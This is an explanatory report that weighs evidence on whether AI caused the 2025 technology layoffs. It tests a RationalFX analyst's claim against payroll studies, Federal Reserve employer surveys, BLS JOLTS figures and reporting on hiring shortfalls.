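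This does not rule out AI layoffs. The researchers counted everyone who left, including people who resigned, so a larger fall in resignations could mask a rise in layoffs. They also cite Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed college graduates in California. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms, which makes it more convincing as a finding about the economy as a whole but less informative about Amazon or Intel.

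### The mix of occupations and unemployment

If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it should make up a shrinking share of all workers. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks this. Its first study covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

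This is good evidence against mass replacement but nearly useless for checking a figure as small as RationalFX's. The United States has roughly 158 million payroll jobs. Even if all 69,840 AI-linked layoffs had been American and AI had replaced every worker, they would amount to 0.04% of US employment. No study of the whole labour market could detect that, so Cohen's claim about the layoffs and Yale's finding about the economy can both be true.

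Studies of unemployment have the same limitation, but they offer a check on the hiring problem, because graduates who cannot find work should be counted as unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Some graduates may have stopped looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted a job. Including them raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

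This does not quite contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed.

### Surveys that ask employers about AI layoffs

A more direct method is to ask employers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York does so every August in its surveys of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), on the bank's research blog, gives the answers from service firms that use AI:

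| Because of AI, in the past six months | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | about 13% | 13% |

No manufacturer reported AI layoffs in either year. The 2025 column covers part of the year RationalFX counted, and 40% of service firms used AI during that period. If 1% of those firms laid people off because of AI, that is about one in 250 of all service firms.

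In the 2025 survey, 13% of service firms expected AI layoffs within six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). The next survey, in which 4% reported AI layoffs, covers a slightly later period, so it is not an exact test of that forecast, but it suggests that many of the expected layoffs did not happen. The same article cites a Dallas Fed survey in which 10% of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers.

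These answers have an advantage over press releases because managers filling in a Fed questionnaire are not trying to impress investors. But the New York Fed counted firms, as Goldman Sachs did, so its percentages do not show how many people lost their jobs. A regional sample may also include few of the technology companies that dominate RationalFX's list. And managers who report hiring fewer people "because of AI" have to guess how many they would have hired without it.

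### Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that do not

Another approach is to compare companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't. For example, the business site Digital Applied (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard studied the use of AI tools among 25,000 employees at 7,000 Danish firms in 2023 and 2024, and found no significant effect on wages or hours. However, the study ends before the layoffs RationalFX counted, and the reported findings cover wages and hours rather than layoffs.

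Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe why it is hard to compare companies that adopt AI with those that don't, since companies choose whether to adopt it. A thriving company can afford new software and also hires more people, which makes AI look good for jobs, while a struggling one may buy the software and cut staff as part of the same plan to save money, which makes AI look bad. Researchers also have trouble telling which companies have adopted AI, because employees use chatbots their employers never paid for.

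HP's plan shows that a company can cut jobs because of what it expects AI to do later, so a study that starts counting when the software arrives would miss those cuts. Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can also make AI look better for employment than it is. Customers may leave a company without AI for a rival that has it, and if the company they leave then lays people off, the study would count those layoffs in the group without AI.

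Even a perfect study of whether AI adoption led to layoffs would not fully show whether AI had replaced the workers. Companies that spend heavily on data centres are among the most enthusiastic adopters of AI, and if they cut staff to help pay for the data centres, researchers would still find that adoption led to layoffs. To find out whether AI had taken over the work, they would also need to know what the laid-off workers did and who or what does it now.

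### Technology layoffs in the official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures layoffs through its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which asks a sample of about 21,000 workplaces each month how many people they hired and how many left. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) estimates that US employers laid off or discharged 1,772,000 people in July 2025. At that rate, US employers dismiss 245,000 people, the number RationalFX counted at technology companies worldwide in 2025, in just over four days.

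JOLTS covers the whole economy and also defines layoffs more broadly. It counts people fired for misconduct or poor work, seasonal workers whose season has ended, and people whose short contracts have run out. The press never reports most of these departures. In July 2026, workplaces with fewer than 250 employees accounted for 78% of private-sector layoffs and discharges, and a tracker that relies on news stories will miss nearly all of those layoffs.

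BLS has no category for technology. It classifies each workplace by its main activity, which scatters the companies on RationalFX's list:

- **Information** covers software publishers, phone companies and web search, along with newspapers, broadcasters and film studios.
- **Professional and business services** covers programming firms and consultancies, along with lawyers, cleaners and temporary staff.
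- **Durable goods manufacturing** covers chip factories, along with car plants and furniture makers.
- **Retail trade** covers online shops, along with supermarkets.

Verizon and much of Microsoft therefore belong to Information, Accenture to professional services and Intel's factories to manufacturing. Amazon's workplaces fall into several categories. CFO Brew reported 527,000 layoffs in professional and business services in March 2026, alongside TrueUp's worldwide count of almost 50,000 technology layoffs that month. The first number is more than ten times the second, but no one can say how many of the 527,000 worked in technology.

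Information is the closest substitute. These are its figures in the September 2026 release:

| Month | Layoffs and discharges in Information | Share of the sector's employees |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 39,000 | 1.4% |
| April 2026 | 55,000 | 2.0% |
| May 2026 | 44,000 | 1.6% |
| June 2026 | 54,000 | 2.0% |
| July 2026 | 40,000 | 1.4% |

The rate rose from 1.3% in March 2025 to 2.4% a year later, according to *March JOLTS Shows Tech Layoffs Up 5x As Retail Openings Surge 58%* (Allerson, 2026). On these figures, the increase came in early 2026, after the year RationalFX covered. Some of it may still reflect layoffs announced in 2025, such as Amazon's October round, because BLS records people when they leave the payroll.

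JOLTS is too imprecise to settle a dispute over tens of thousands of jobs. When BLS published its January 2026 figures, it lowered its estimate of the previous month's layoffs by 96,000, to 1.7 million (BLS, 2026). That revision alone is larger than RationalFX's full-year figure for AI layoffs. In the Information sector, the layoff rate has to move by 0.7 percentage points in a month for BLS to consider the change statistically significant, so the 0.5-point rise in March 2026 was not significant (BLS, *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*, 2026).

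JOLTS also says nothing about causes, since BLS asks employers how many people they dismissed and not why.

### The "20-year high" in technology layoffs

*AI Surge Drives Tech Sector Layoff Rate To 20-Year High* (Scott, 2026), published in Foreign Policy Journal in August 2026, took its layoff rate from the JOLTS figures for the Information sector. That rate rose by 0.7 percentage points in June to 2.3%, with 63,000 layoffs.

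Scott's own text does not support the headline. The June rate was below March's 2.4%, so it was not the highest of the year. The six-month average had reached 2.0%, which Scott called the second-highest reading on record, above the peaks of the 2001 and 2008 recessions. The highest was probably in 2020, when the pandemic closed cinemas and film sets. If so, the 2026 average was not a 20-year high either.

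BLS then revised the June figures down to 54,000 layoffs and a rate of 2.0%. This shrank the monthly rise from 0.7 points to 0.4, well below what BLS considers significant. But it lowered the six-month average by only about 0.05 points, so Scott's better claim, that layoffs in Information were unusually frequent in the first half of 2026, may well still hold. In July the rate fell back to 1.4%, the same as a year earlier.

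The article also overstates Oracle's share of the losses. Scott wrote that Oracle's 21,000 job cuts were a third of the sector's losses for the quarter, but they are exactly a third of 63,000, the figure for June alone. The revised total for April to June is 153,000, and 21,000 is 14% of that. Even 14% is too high, because Oracle's cuts were worldwide and JOLTS covers only the United States.

The headline's "AI surge" comes from company statements and from Challenger's record of the reasons employers give. Scott found one unusually direct statement in Oracle's annual report, where the company told investors that adopting AI had resulted in workforce reductions and might continue to do so. This is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview because a company faces legal consequences for misleading investors in such a report, but Oracle did not say how many jobs were involved.

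### Whether AI was the dominant force

One argument that people exaggerate AI's role is that the American labour market looked ordinary while AI spread. In October 2026 employers laid off 1% of their workers, a rate near historic lows, and Irwin (2026) noted in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings were growing fastest in some of the fields most exposed to AI. Finance and insurance had 162,000 more openings than in September. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quoted Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, on claims that AI was replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Even Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose reports supply many of the headlines about AI layoffs, found in its *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for July that hiring was up 25% on the previous year. Andy Challenger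 concluded that AI was shifting the labour market but "not dismantling it".

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November instead of adding the 90,000 that forecasters expected. But unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

People who think AI's role is understated can accept all of these figures, because their argument is about workers companies never hired. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the campaign group RAISE US calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) quote the researchers as saying, "The missing workers aren't being laid off." White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the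 economy added 4.4 million jobs. If AI accounted for only 5% of the 1.5 million, that would be 75,000 jobs, more than all the layoffs RationalFX linked to AI.

A trend line is a weak counterfactual, though, because the shortfall includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The decline in white-collar employment also began more than a year before August 2024, when only 25% of the service firms in the New York Fed's survey were using AI.

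Still, the evidence suggests that AI has reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey, firms that had hired fewer people because of AI outnumbered those that had laid people off because of it by 12 to 1. Human resources executives told researchers at Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, that companies had merged roles and chosen not to fill vacancies. The payroll data show the same pattern for young workers, but can't establish that AI caused it.

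All this makes Cohen's claim harder to defend, because he was explaining layoffs, where researchers have found the least evidence that AI has had an effect. To be the dominant force behind 244,851 layoffs, AI would have to explain more of them than over-hiring, interest rates or any other single cause, and nobody has estimated those shares. The claim could still be true, because about half of RationalFX's total comes from seven companies, and AI could have mattered much more at those seven than in the wider economy. Checking this would require internal records of who did the work before and after the cuts, which Cohen did not cite. He also conceded in the same statement that the restructurings had not always made companies more efficient immediately, which is hard to reconcile with software having already taken over the work.

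### Whether the cuts were permanent

RationalFX printed Cohen's statement under the heading "2025's Job Cuts were Permanent", but Cohen wrote only that "many" of them were, with companies eliminating entire roles. He wrote this within days of the end of the year, too early for anyone to know which jobs would return.

A company can eliminate jobs permanently without getting smaller. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in its two large rounds of 2025, when it had about 228,000 employees. In July 2026, according to Scott, it cut another 4,800, or about 2.1% of its workforce, implying that it then employed about 229,000 people. Both totals are approximate, but Microsoft must have hired roughly as many people as it lost in between. The new employees may have very different skills from the ones who left, so the old roles could still be gone.

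Other companies on the list also kept recruiting. TCS hired 18,500 people in the same quarter that it let about 6,000 go, and Accenture expected to grow in 2026. IBM was reportedly moving jobs to India. An American whose job moves abroad has lost it permanently, but the role still exists, so AI has not eliminated it. Intel fits Cohen's description better because it had planned to become a smaller company and ended the year with far fewer employees.

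Figures for the whole industry give his claim some support. The Information sector had 342,000 fewer jobs in spring 2026 than in November 2022, a fall of 11%, according to the careers site Careeronaut (2026). It lost another 23,000 in August, compared with an average of 8,000 a month over the previous year, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). Job openings in the sector fell 39%, from 157,000 in July 2025 to 96,000 in July 2026. The sector has not yet replaced the jobs it lost, though some of them were in film, television and newspapers.

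Employers in the Information sector hired 68,000 people in July 2026, almost as many as the 70,000 who left. James (2026) reported in *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* that technology led all industries in both hiring and layoffs in Challenger's data for May. Someone who lost a technology job in 2025 might therefore have found another, possibly at a company that was also laying people off.

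Some of the cuts that RationalFX called permanent had not happened when the release came out in January 2026. Most of the people in Amazon's Washington notice were still on the payroll, and HP had until October 2028 to decide whether to cut 4,000 jobs or 6,000.
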